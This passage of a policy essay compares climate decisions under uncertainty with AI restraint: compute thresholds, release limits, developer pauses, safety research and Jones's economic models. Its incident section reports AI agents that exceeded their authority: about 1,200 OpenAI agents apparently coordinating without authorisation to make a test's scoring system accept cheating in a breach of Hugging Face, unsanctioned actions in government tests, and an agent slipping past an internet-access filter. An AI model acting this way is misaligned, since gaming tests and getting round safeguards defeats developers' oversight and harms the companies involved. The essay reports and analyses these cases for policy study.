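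These measurements have not removed the ambiguity about climate sensitivity. Forster and colleagues estimate that greenhouse gases alone have caused 1.63°C of warming, with a likely range of 1.1 to 2.1°C. Other human influences, mainly particles that reflect sunlight, have offset 0.26°C of it, but the offset could be as large as 0.8°C or might not exist. Because thermometers record only the combined effect, a sensitive climate with strong cooling from particles fits the temperature record about as well as an insensitive climate with weak cooling.

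The energy imbalance has also grown faster than scientists expected. Forster and colleagues list a higher climate sensitivity among the possible explanations, along with measurement errors, changes in clouds and a faster decline in the cooling from particles. So decades of observation can leave several models credible, as the climate argument requires. But the record does establish that emissions cause warming under all of these models.

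### Correcting mistakes along the way

Suppose governments could halve global emissions now but waited ten years. The delay would add 210 billion tonnes of emissions and, by the formula, about 0.09°C of warming. That estimate uses a coefficient of 0.45°C. Across the IPCC's likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C, the added warming would be between 0.06 and 0.13°C. The delay does harm under every model, and the most harm where the climate is most responsive, as premise 3 requires. Cutting emissions would still be worthwhile after the ten years.

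Governments could not quickly tell from atmospheric measurements alone whether a new policy was working. According to Arab News' *Greenhouse gas levels reach new record high*, the WMO found in 2021 that the economic slowdown during the Covid-19 pandemic had no discernible effect on greenhouse gas levels. Cutting emissions by 5 percent for one year keeps about 2 billion tonnes out of the air, but land and oceans would have absorbed half of that, so the concentration ends up only about 0.1 ppm lower than it would have been. Natural variation is much larger. The annual increase fell from 3.6 to 2.8 ppm between 2024 and 2025, mostly because forests recovered and fires declined after a strong El Niño.

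A government trying to limit warming can see changes in emissions years before it sees any effect on temperature, and it relies on physics to connect the two. The Global Carbon Budget project expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline*, partly because the war in Iran raised oil prices. Its researchers expect a rebound when the oil market calms down, and they project that total carbon dioxide emissions will still rise, to 43.3 billion tonnes, because of fires and deforestation.

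Correction has limits because emissions already in the air stay there. Forster and colleagues estimate that from the start of 2026 people could emit another 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and keep an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. At current rates, people will emit that much in about three years. Returning to 1.5°C afterwards would mean removing carbon dioxide from the air. Removal should reverse a small overshoot about as effectively as emissions caused it, but some models suggest it works less well for a large one. Crossing a tipping point of the kind Lemoine and Traeger modelled would end this rough symmetry between emitting and removing carbon dioxide. The contrast with AI is therefore weakest for extreme warming, which is the main basis of the climate argument.

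### AI systems that exceeded their authority

The most serious AI incident on record is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, coordinated the breach over several days. Their report draws on six days at OpenAI. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that communicated with one another without authorisation. The agents were trying to get a test's scoring system to accept cheating.

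The UK government's AI Security Institute found something similar on a smaller scale. In one of its tests, AI systems took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. That is 8 percent of runs, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be from 4 to 15 percent. If the actions had been spread at random, they would have appeared in about 18 runs, so a system that took one was apparently more likely to take another in the same run.

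These incidents support the claim that AI systems sometimes exceed the scope their developers authorise, including in actions against a real company. The model set can no longer include a model in which a leading developer's safeguards reliably prevent this. That is a real change for anyone who thought the idea of an AI system escaping its limits was speculative.

They do not establish how likely a catastrophe is or how large it would be. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigations of such incidents to find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Until someone answers those questions, even the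 chance of a second breach is hard to estimate. The institute's 8 percent depends on the situations the testers chose, and ordinary use might produce a much higher or lower rate.

The July breach should change people's beliefs only to the extent that their models gave it different probabilities. Suppose a severe model gave an 80 percent chance of such a breach by now and a mild model gave 50 percent. A policymaker who gave the severe model a weight of 10 percent beforehand should raise it to about 15 percent. If both models made the breach equally likely, the weights should not change. Most people who argue about the incident have not said what their model predicted before it, so each side can easily count it as confirmation.

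Counting smaller incidents does not help much in estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe either. Grey and Segerie cite a database of more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, such as car crashes and biased hiring decisions. They reserve the word "catastrophic" for events that affect about 10 percent of the world's population. To extrapolate from these incidents to catastrophes, we would need to know how quickly incidents become rarer as they become larger.

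Suppose, generously, that each of 1,000 incidents harmed at least 800 people. If incidents become ten times rarer with every tenfold increase in the number of people harmed, we should expect 0.001 of them to harm at least 800 million. If they become ten times rarer only with every hundredfold increase, we should expect one. The recorded cases might show which pattern holds among small incidents, but not whether it continues at sizes nobody has seen. Extrapolation is less reliable here than for asteroids, because a biased hiring system and a loss of control have much less in common than a small asteroid and a large one.

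Grey and Segerie point out that people cannot learn from an existential catastrophe and install better safeguards afterwards, so they can learn only from lesser failures, if those come first. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last one we get. That is a personal view, which the investigation did not test. But if it is right, several years without a visible incident would be hard to interpret. They could mean that developers had fixed the problem (OpenAI did pause some training after the incidents) or that newer systems had become better at avoiding notice, a possibility that does not arise with carbon dioxide.

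### Evidence on speed

Whether less serious failures come first depends partly on how fast AI improves. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, the best like-for-like AI score rose from 0.5 percent in March 2026 to 62.7 percent in September. Someone who checked once a year could have seen a score near zero one year and above 50 percent the next.

A score can jump without a jump in the underlying ability. If a task has ten steps and a system must get all of them right, a system that gets each step right 59 percent of the time completes the task in 0.5 percent of attempts. At 95 percent per step, it completes the task in about 60 percent of attempts. A steady improvement of less than a factor of two in the reliability of each step therefore takes the system from almost always failing the task to usually completing it.

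This should worry anyone who hopes for a gradual warning, even if it might seem reassuring about ARC-AGI-3. Harm may also depend on completing whole tasks. If a dangerous operation has ten steps, nearly every attempt will fail until shortly before success becomes common, even if AI improves smoothly at every step. To get an early warning, an observer would have to measure performance on the individual steps and know which ones matter. Climate scientists can do the equivalent because they know the steps from emissions to temperature, but someone monitoring AI would also have to guess which operation to look for.

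The evidence against an imminent runaway acceleration concerns AI's contribution to its own development. Cunningham and co-authors found in September 2026 that research feedback loops are not yet self-sustaining. In such a loop, better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. A simple version shows what is at stake. Let an initial improvement lead to a further improvement $r$ times as large, which leads to another $r$ times as large again. If $r$ is below one, the total is

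$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

When $r$ is 0.5, the loop doubles the initial improvement and then dies out. At 0.9, it multiplies the improvement by ten. At one or above, the sum has no limit, and the loop continues until something else, such as a shortage of chips, stops it.

The finding is compatible with the ARC-AGI-3 result, because people and money can produce very fast progress without a self-sustaining loop. It counts against models in which such a loop has already begun. It is less reassuring about the next few years, because small changes in $r$ matter most when $r$ is close to one. Raising $r$ from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half an improvement to the total, while raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 adds more than thirteen. We would learn more from monitoring the trend in $r$ than from a single reading below one.

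Neither result shows whether AI harm would be sudden. Even fast progress could leave time for many visible, recoverable failures, and failure could come abruptly after slow progress if a system waited to act until it could succeed.

### Losing control gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, describes a route that involves no sudden event. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to give some weight to what those people want. If AI systems can do the work more cheaply, that dependence weakens, and institutions can prosper with less regard for human interests.

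The losses could reinforce one another. Companies that employ few people could use their wealth to influence governments that no longer rely on taxing wages, and AI-generated media could shape what voters ask for. Each decision to replace a person with AI might still look sensible on its own. Kulveit and co-authors think the result could be a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly an existential catastrophe.

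Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison. Their governments need less from taxpayers, and many are less answerable to the public. But Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil and has kept them, so citizens don't have to lose influence when their government depends less on them. The argument describes a plausible mechanism but not how fast it operates, and no observed case comes close to the endpoint.

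This route resembles global warming much more than an abrupt escape does. The harm accumulates, and governments could track parts of it with measures such as the share of national income that goes to wages or the share of tax revenue that comes from them. These measures would be less precisely linked to harm than emissions are to temperature, and both shares can fall for other reasons. But as with warming, a policymaker who acted late might still prevent some of the loss.

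However, gradual harm is not always correctable. Warming does not by itself take away people's ability to cut emissions, but in the process that Kulveit and co-authors describe, the public gradually loses its influence over the institutions that would have to change course. A society might not see the problem clearly until it could do little about it. The incidents of 2026 are evidence about systems that overstep their authority. They provide almost no evidence about this slower process, which could continue even if every system obeyed its user.

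### Weights, methods and chips as a stock

An advocate of AI restraint might still look for something that accumulates as carbon dioxide does. Carbon dioxide suits the climate argument because it stays in the atmosphere for a long time, a tonne adds about the same warming whoever emits it, and more of it is worse under every credible model. Three things that build up as AI develops share some of these properties.

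| | How long it lasts | How it adds up | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | Centuries | Tonne by tonne | More is worse |
| Released model weights | Indefinitely | The most capable model matters most | Mostly worse for misuse, with some benefit to defenders |
| Published methods | Indefinitely | They multiply the effect of chips | Better or worse, depending on the method |
| Installed chips | Some years | Roughly chip by chip | Depends on how people use them |

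Weights are the numbers that a trained AI model runs on. When a developer publishes them, anyone can make a copy and nobody can recall the copies. They therefore outlast carbon dioxide, part of which the ocean absorbs. But the danger from published weights does not accumulate as warming does. If many people already have a model that can help make a weapon, a second model of the same ability adds little danger.

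That changes what restraint achieves. Suppose one company plans to release a model that scores 80 on a scale of dangerous ability, and another plans to release one that scores 78. Stopping the first release lowers the highest available ability by only 2 points. Closing a coal plant prevents all its future emissions, unless other plants burn more to replace it. Defenders can also reduce the danger from a given set of weights by repairing the weaknesses it could exploit, whereas preparing for climate change does not make a tonne of carbon dioxide harmless.

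Published methods are equally hard to withdraw, but it is not clear that having fewer of them would be safer, because they include techniques for detecting deception in AI systems as well as techniques for training dangerous models cheaply. Methods can also increase what existing hardware can do. If a better algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a given model, existing chips can train twice as many such models in the same time. This is more like a sudden increase in the warming that each tonne of carbon dioxide causes than like extra carbon dioxide.

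Chips come closest to something an inspector could count, and their computing power adds up in a fairly simple way. But they wear out or become obsolete within years, which makes them more like methane than carbon dioxide, because methane leaves the atmosphere much faster. A coal plant may be an even closer comparison, because a chip is equipment that can produce danger rather than the danger itself. The chip's owner can switch it off or use it for something harmless, such as weather forecasting.

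The stock of chips can also change much faster than the stock of carbon dioxide. If the computing power added each year kept doubling, the latest year's additions would make up half of all the computing power ever installed. Pausing additions for a year would then leave the stock at half of what it would otherwise have been at every later date, while pausing emissions for a year would reduce the carbon dioxide people have added to the air by about 2 percent. Once growth in computing power resumed, though, the stock would reach each level only one year late.

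A year without emissions would also only delay warming if people later emitted the same tonnes. Such a year lowers peak warming because governments plan to eventually stop adding carbon dioxide, so a tonne avoided now can reduce the final total. But the stock of chips has no final total unless governments set one.

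## Evidence on the levers: emissions, compute and pauses

A government can limit a stock only if it has a lever, a quantity that policy can act on to reduce a risk. The ambiguity argument works only if using the lever helps most under the worst models, and if its cost varies less from model to model than the harm it prevents. Emissions nearly meet both conditions. The levers people propose for AI, which are compute thresholds, limits on release, pauses and safety research, all meet them less well.

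### Why emissions are a good lever

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere within a year or two, so a tonne from a Polish power station warms the planet nearly as much as a tonne from a truck in Texas. A government therefore doesn't need to know which emissions are dangerous. It can also calculate most emissions from fuel sales records and the known carbon content of each fuel. Emissions from deforestation and leaking gas pipes are harder to measure.

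Governments can also put a price on emissions. Under a tax of $50 a tonne, firms cut emissions wherever that costs less than $50 and pay the tax on the rest, so no firm has to spend more than $50 to avoid a tonne. If cutting turns out to be harder than expected, the tax produces smaller cuts, not a higher cost per tonne. A cap on total emissions fixes the quantity and leaves the price uncertain. The total cost is uncertain under either policy, but a tax limits how far the cost per tonne can exceed expectations, which supports premise 4.

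A country that cuts emissions alone loses some of the benefit through leakage. Some of its factories move to countries without a carbon tax, and its lower demand for fuel reduces the price for other countries, which then burn more. If 20 of every 100 tonnes it cuts reappear abroad, the policy achieves 80 percent of the apparent reduction. That share is the same whether climate sensitivity is 2°C or 6°C, because factory owners respond to taxes and fuel prices, not to climate sensitivity. Cuts therefore still help most where the climate is most sensitive, and Premise 3 would fail only if leakage exceeded 100 percent.

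### Why governments can monitor compute

Compute is the AI lever that most resembles emissions. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why governments can monitor and control it:

- Training a large model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity, which is hard to hide.
- Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can refuse to provide them. It is much harder to keep people away from data, algorithms or trained models.
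- Computing power is easy to measure and report.
- A small number of companies dominate the main steps in designing and making the chips.

Existing laws already set compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and places extra duties on its developer, if training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps). *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that all existing thresholds of this kind apply to training and none to inference, which means running a trained model.

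*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes what a stricter regime would need. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as do Yudkowsky and Soares, and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. Under his plan, states would ban training runs above a compute threshold, gather all large groups of chips into monitored data centres, and track every new chip from the factory. They would also restrict research that could make the threshold useless, and check that other states were complying. People could keep using existing models that were not dangerous.

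The plan concentrates on training because inference is far harder to control. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but it can then run on a few. A developer could delete a dangerous model, but its weights fit into about a terabyte, and no one yet knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Compute is therefore a strong lever before developers train a dangerous model and a weak one afterwards, whereas emissions remain a usable lever at any level of warming.

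### How loosely compute tracks danger

Training compute is a poor predictor of the danger governments want to limit, mainly because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

Estimates of this saving run from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The low figure is from a 2024 study by Ho and co-authors, which covered 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The high figure is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers 2023 to 2025 and adds post-training, in which developers refine the model's behaviour and reasoning. For each level of capability, MIRI fitted a line through the models that reached that level with the least compute so far. The median line implies a 16-fold saving each year, and a subjectively weighted average implies 60-fold.

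All these figures are weak. Developers seldom disclose how much compute they use, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so researchers have few models to compare. Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, gives a best guess of 10-fold a year in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

The difference matters a great deal for how long a threshold would last. Suppose a dangerous model today would need $R$ times as much compute as the threshold allows, and the requirement falls by a factor of $g$ each year. Developers can then train it legally after

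$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

years.

| Yearly saving | Threshold fails after, if $R$ is 10 | Threshold fails after, if $R$ is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 50 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 24 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

A government could keep lowering the threshold, but this would catch more harmless training runs, and eventually a dangerous run would need so few chips that nobody could monitor them. This is why Barnett thinks a restriction lasting more than a few months would probably have to cover some research as well as chips.

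The table may make thresholds look less effective than they are, because some of the savings seem to depend on scale. In an experiment Epoch AI describes, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. If many improvements help only in large training runs, a cap on those runs would slow the savings too. Developers also save compute by training small models on the output of large ones, which would be weaker under a cap. Epoch AI is cautious about the experiment, though, because applying its results to today's models means extrapolating to runs about 100,000 times larger.

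GPT-5 shows how quickly the link between training compute and capability can weaken. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 performed better on many useful tasks. Developers had found post-training methods that let a model reason at length before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that, with these methods, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match a model that would otherwise have needed $200 million of pre-training. It expected the next generation to use more compute again, once developers had learned to apply the methods to larger models. Its comparison also covers only the final training run, and a regulator who included the experiments behind each model would probably have seen compute increase.

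Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The data behind the index show how the European threshold would classify four well-known models.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capability score | Above $10^{25}$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 126 | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ | 147 | Yes |
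| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 150 | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 148 | No |

On these estimates, the threshold applies to GPT-4 but misses a far more capable model from three years later. Grok 4 took nearly ninety times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, yet their scores are too close to say which is better. Epoch AI calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but the errors would have to be very large for compute and ability to be closely related. The index measures general ability rather than danger, but a threshold that sorts models badly by ability is unlikely to pick out the dangerous ones.

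Developers can also make a model more capable after training. They can let it reason for longer, which uses inference compute that no threshold counts, or fine-tune it for a particular purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of pre-training compute, and quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Barnett is less worried about long reasoning, because it may become dangerous only on chip clusters large enough that inspectors would already be monitoring them.

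For the ambiguity argument, when compute thresholds fail matters more than how often. If software improves quickly, dangerous systems arrive sooner and the threshold also stops working sooner. A compute threshold is therefore weakest under some of the most worrying models, which is the opposite of what premise 3 requires. It would satisfy premise 3 if AI became dangerous only at a scale of compute that better software couldn't substitute for, but researchers don't know whether that is the case.

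### Keeping models from the public

A developer can also train a powerful model but withhold its weights. The benefit depends on how soon someone else publishes an equally good model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in May 2026 that the best models with published weights had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the capabilities index. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest, which would make it seven or eight months. Even so, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* predicts that any new ability will be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

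A few months can be valuable. If a model is good at finding software flaws, its developer can give defenders early access so they can fix the flaws before attackers get a similar model. Making the benefit last longer would require limits on every developer near the frontier, including those whose business depends on publishing weights.

Release limits are effective against misuse but do very little to prevent loss of control. The breach of Hugging Face happened during one of OpenAI's own tests, so a ban on publishing weights would not have prevented it. If a policymaker's worst-case model of the risk is one in which a system escapes from its developer, a release limit barely improves the outcome under that model, though it helps under less severe ones.

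### What developers stopped in 2026

Until 2026, a pause by a leading AI company was mostly hypothetical. After the July breach, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI says it fairly quickly restored a more limited way to execute code, then checked its other work case by case before letting it resume.

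OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the company also stopped some training of its leading models for two weeks, including some for Astra, its next flagship. It used the time to isolate its systems better, restrict their network access, monitor them more closely and strengthen alignment training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI was delaying Astra's release, possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of what the model could do in cyberattacks.

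The training pause became public on August 18, when Forlini (2026) reported it in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a significant number of workloads as still paused, pending a move to more secure systems. OpenAI held back its larger reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for longer than two weeks and restarted a big one on August 28. It paused again in late September. OpenAI said that on September 20 an agent in a training run had slipped past a filter meant to limit its internet access.

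Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said on August 31 that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In February, according to Axios, it had withdrawn a more ambitious commitment to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them.

Nobody has measured how any of these pauses affected the risk of catastrophe. The September incident suggests that OpenAI's improvements hadn't blocked every way to escape, but it doesn't show how many escapes they prevented. OpenAI could measure their effect on incidents, though not on catastrophe, by giving the same agents the same tasks under the old and new controls and counting how often they exceeded their authority.

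The costs are almost as unclear. OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figures. With a carbon tax, economists can at least debate a figure in dollars per tonne.

It's also unclear how much we can learn from these pauses about the restraint that worried people want. They were short and voluntary, and they affected only part of each company's work. They may have been worthwhile as a chance to fix problems, but their effects are poor evidence about a mandatory pause of several years for all developers.

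### Safety research and the missing baseline

Governments might pay for safety research, or require developers to do more of it. The budget for this research is easier to measure than the protection it provides. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. The next section covers the paper's formal model.

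Ambiguity about research productivity can work against premise 3. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, and we consider two models. Each unit of research halves the remaining risk in the optimistic model but removes only a tenth of it in the pessimistic one.

| | Hopeful model | Discouraging model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no research | 20% | 20% |
| Reduction from the first unit | 10 points | 2 points |
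| Risk after five units | 0.6% | 11.8% |
| Reduction from the sixth unit | 0.3 points | 1.2 points |

The first unit of research does the most good under the more optimistic model, so an ambiguity-averse policymaker values it less than an ambiguity-neutral one does. By the sixth unit, the ambiguity-averse policymaker values the research more, because the optimistic model has hardly any risk left to remove. Ambiguity aversion could therefore discourage a government from starting a research programme and later encourage it to expand the same programme. If the first unit is inexpensive, ambiguity aversion is a reason to value the research slightly less, but hardly ever a reason to reject it.

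Measuring the effect of safety work also requires some idea of what would have happened without it. Malcolm Sharpe, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI Snake Oil, raised this in a comment under *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, using asteroids as an example. If we were certain to deflect any asteroid that threatened us, the probability of extinction from one would be near zero, but we would still need to deflect them, so the useful figure is the risk if nobody acts.

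Sharpe argues that this figure does not exist for AI. If nobody acts, nobody builds AI and there is no risk. Forecasters seem to imagine a world in which AI becomes more capable while safety does not improve, but companies work on controlling their systems because customers want products that follow instructions. Climate change also results from human activity, but Sharpe thinks economists can separate business as usual from mitigation reasonably cleanly, because a firm has no reason to care about its own emissions without a tax or some other incentive. He concludes that a probabilistic approach to AI risk is useless.

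Replies to Sharpe, which appear without names in AI as Normal Technology's copy of the thread, point out that we separate safety from function all the time. One compares AI companies to a factory farmer, who has a financial reason to keep cows alive but not to treat them well. Commercial pressure may likewise produce systems that avoid embarrassing their makers but not systems that are safe when they become powerful. If so, a baseline that includes only ordinary product safety would still make sense.

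Sharpe's comparison also makes climate policy look a little better than it should. People install solar panels because they are cheap as well as clean, and anyone forecasting business as usual has to guess how many will. The larger problem is with his conclusion, because a decision under ambiguity only requires comparing two specified policies, as the 2025 Delphi study attempted to do, and one of them can be the present law.

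The overlap between safety and product development still makes safety research hard to require by law. Gan notes that a rule reserving a minimum share of compute for safety would require the regulator to observe how developers classify their compute. A developer could comply by relabelling work it would have done anyway. For example, OpenAI's new network controls are a safety measure, but any company would want them after its software had broken into another firm. Companies can cheat with carbon credits in a similar way, but they cannot relabel coal as something else.

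### Rivals who carry on

If one developer stops, others can continue. Gan reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the closest rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. A two-week pause would use about 4 percent of that year, while a two-year pause would let the rival take the lead.

This resembles leakage, but the difference matters for premise 3. Leakage takes away the same share of the benefit however the climate turns out, whereas rivals take away most of the benefit in the worlds where AI is most dangerous, if the danger comes from reckless developers racing each other. If rivals were few and cautious, one company's pause might persuade them to follow, but the risk would have been lower to begin with. Leakage in AI could even exceed 100 percent, because a careful developer that stops may leave the most advanced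 systems to a careless one. When Anthropic explained why it withdrew its commitment, it likewise began with the case of one developer that pauses to put safety measures in place.

Advocates of restraint can reply that this objection applies only to a unilateral pause. If an agreement also bound the reckless developers, the racing world would change from the one where restraint achieves least to the one where it achieves most. Barnett argues that such an agreement is possible for now because the United States and China lead both AI development and world politics, and each could bring its allies along. He cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites although neither trusted the other. Inspectors could use satellite images and records of electricity use and chip sales to look for hidden data centres.

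Compute is useful for a treaty even though the number of chips is a poor measure of risk. A treaty needs something that each side can count inside the other's territory, and chips can be counted. But Barnett lists many obstacles. Smugglers may have moved chips without any record, states may stockpile them before an agreement takes effect, and armies will not want foreign inspectors in their data centres. He doubts that world leaders would accept this kind of inspection today. If they mistrusted the monitoring, they might have to switch the chips off. That would make restraint a much greater sacrifice, because they would also lose the benefits of existing AI.

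Barnett therefore recommends cheaper steps first, such as tracking chips and building devices that report their location. These steps keep restraint possible later without imposing any now. Their value depends on governments recognising the danger in time to act, and he concedes that no reliable sign may appear before it's too late.

### The levers and the three cases

In Case 1 of the worked example, acting helps most if the dangerous model is right. In Case 2, it helps only if the safer model is right. In Case 3, the ambiguity is about the cost of acting. Emission cuts fit Case 1, but most of the AI levers fit it only under conditions that nobody has shown to hold.

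| Lever | Closest case | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Emission cuts | Case 1 | Leakage above 100 percent, or costs as large and uncertain as the damage |
| Compute threshold | Case 2, if better software soon replaces compute | Evidence that AI is dangerous only after very large training runs, which would make it Case 1 |
| Release limits | Case 2, if the worst model is loss of control | If the worst model is misuse and other developers also hold back, Case 1 |
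| A pause by one developer | Case 2, because rivals continue in the worst model | Rivals who also stop |
| A verified international pause | Case 1 in its effect on risk, Case 3 in its cost | A credible estimate of what the world would give up |
| Safety research | Case 2 for the first efforts, Case 1 for later ones | Measurements of how much risk the research removes |

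## Formal models of AI policy under uncertainty

Economists can enter an emissions target into DICE and calculate its benefits and costs under each climate model. They have no equivalent for AI, but since 2023 they have built smaller models of what would be lost through restraint, when it is worth waiting for more information, how to limit a firm that knows more than its regulator, and whether a government can limit both danger and delay.

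### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how long a society should run an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone. Running it for $T$ years multiplies consumption by $e^{gT}$, where $g$ is the growth rate, and leaves a probability of survival of $e^{-\delta T}$, where $\delta$ is the yearly risk of extinction. In the simplest version, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount forever. If death counts as zero, society chooses $T$ to maximise

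$$e^{-\delta T}\, u\big(c_0 e^{gT}\big)$$

Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

$$v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c} \le \frac{g}{\delta}$$

Here $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is typically valued at about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so $v$ is about 6.

Jones sets growth at 10 percent a year, five times the long-run American rate. He tries risks of 1 and 2 percent a year, which he calls "completely made up". The parameter $\gamma$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer, as $\eta$ did in the climate formula.

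| | Years of AI at 1% risk | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction | Years of AI at 2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 1$ | 40 | 55 | 33% | 0 |
| $\gamma = 2$ | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| $\gamma = 3$ | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

At a risk of 1 percent, $g/\delta$ is 10, so society should continue running the AI until consumption has grown enough to raise $v$ from 6 to 10. When $\gamma$ is 1, $v$ rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow 55-fold. When $\gamma$ is 2, $v$ rises much faster, and a 57 percent increase in consumption is enough. At a risk of 2 percent, $g/\delta$ is 5, which is already below 6, so society should not run the AI at all.

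Faster growth does not change the cautious result much. When $\gamma$ is 2, Jones's figures imply that utility is 6 today and cannot exceed 7, however rich people become. A society with those preferences would accept a one-off extinction risk of at most one in seven, even in return for unlimited consumption.

Jones considers the two risk rates separately, but we can also treat them as a model set. With $\gamma = 1$ and equal weights, an ambiguity-neutral society would run the AI for about seven and a half years. Under maxmin it would never start, because the 2 percent model is worse for any period of use and every year of AI does net harm under it. Never starting gives the same utility under both models, so restraint removes the ambiguity. This is the structure of Case 1, and the climate argument carries over.

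The result carries over because growth is the same in both models. But Jones thinks AI is most likely to be dangerous in the worlds where it would raise living standards most. Suppose one model has 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, and another has 2 percent growth and no risk. With $\gamma = 1$, the first year of AI adds about 0.04 to utility under the dangerous model (0.10 from growth, minus 1 percent of 6) and 0.02 under the safe one. The dangerous model is no longer the worst in the set, so an ambiguity-averse society would give the danger less weight, as in the earlier example of an AI that transforms the economy.

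### Longer lives and the cost of delay

In Jones's model, a $\gamma$ of 2 or more leads to caution, but even people who care little for extra consumption may accept a large existential risk if AI also leads to medical advances that reduce mortality. Longer life does not lose value as quickly as extra consumption does, and Jones points out that reductions in mortality are measured in the same units as existential risk.

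About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually halve death rates, a pause that delayed it by a year would lead to roughly 30 million more deaths. In a population of about 8.2 billion, that is about as many as the expected deaths from a 0.4 percent chance of killing everyone alive. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent. At that estimate, a year's delay would save barely more lives than it lost, even if it removed all of the risk. At the AI experts' median estimate of 3 percent, the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it removed about an eighth of the risk.

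This count makes delay look worse than it is in two ways. Most people who die in a given year are old, so delay loses fewer years of life than the number of deaths suggests, and the count gives no value to future generations. But it also leaves out every benefit of AI other than saving lives, which makes delay look better than it is. Nobody knows whether AI would halve death rates, so a policymaker has to treat the harm from delay as ambiguous too.

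A government can also try to make AI safer without delaying it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, avoiding it could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year. In the published chapter, Jones finds that at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

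These sums depend on how effective the spending is. A programme that removed only a tenth of a 1 percent risk would be worth $10,000 per person, or about half a percent of GDP a year for twenty years. Jones told Stanford's business school in January 2026 that he could not say exactly what the right number is (Gilson, 2026).

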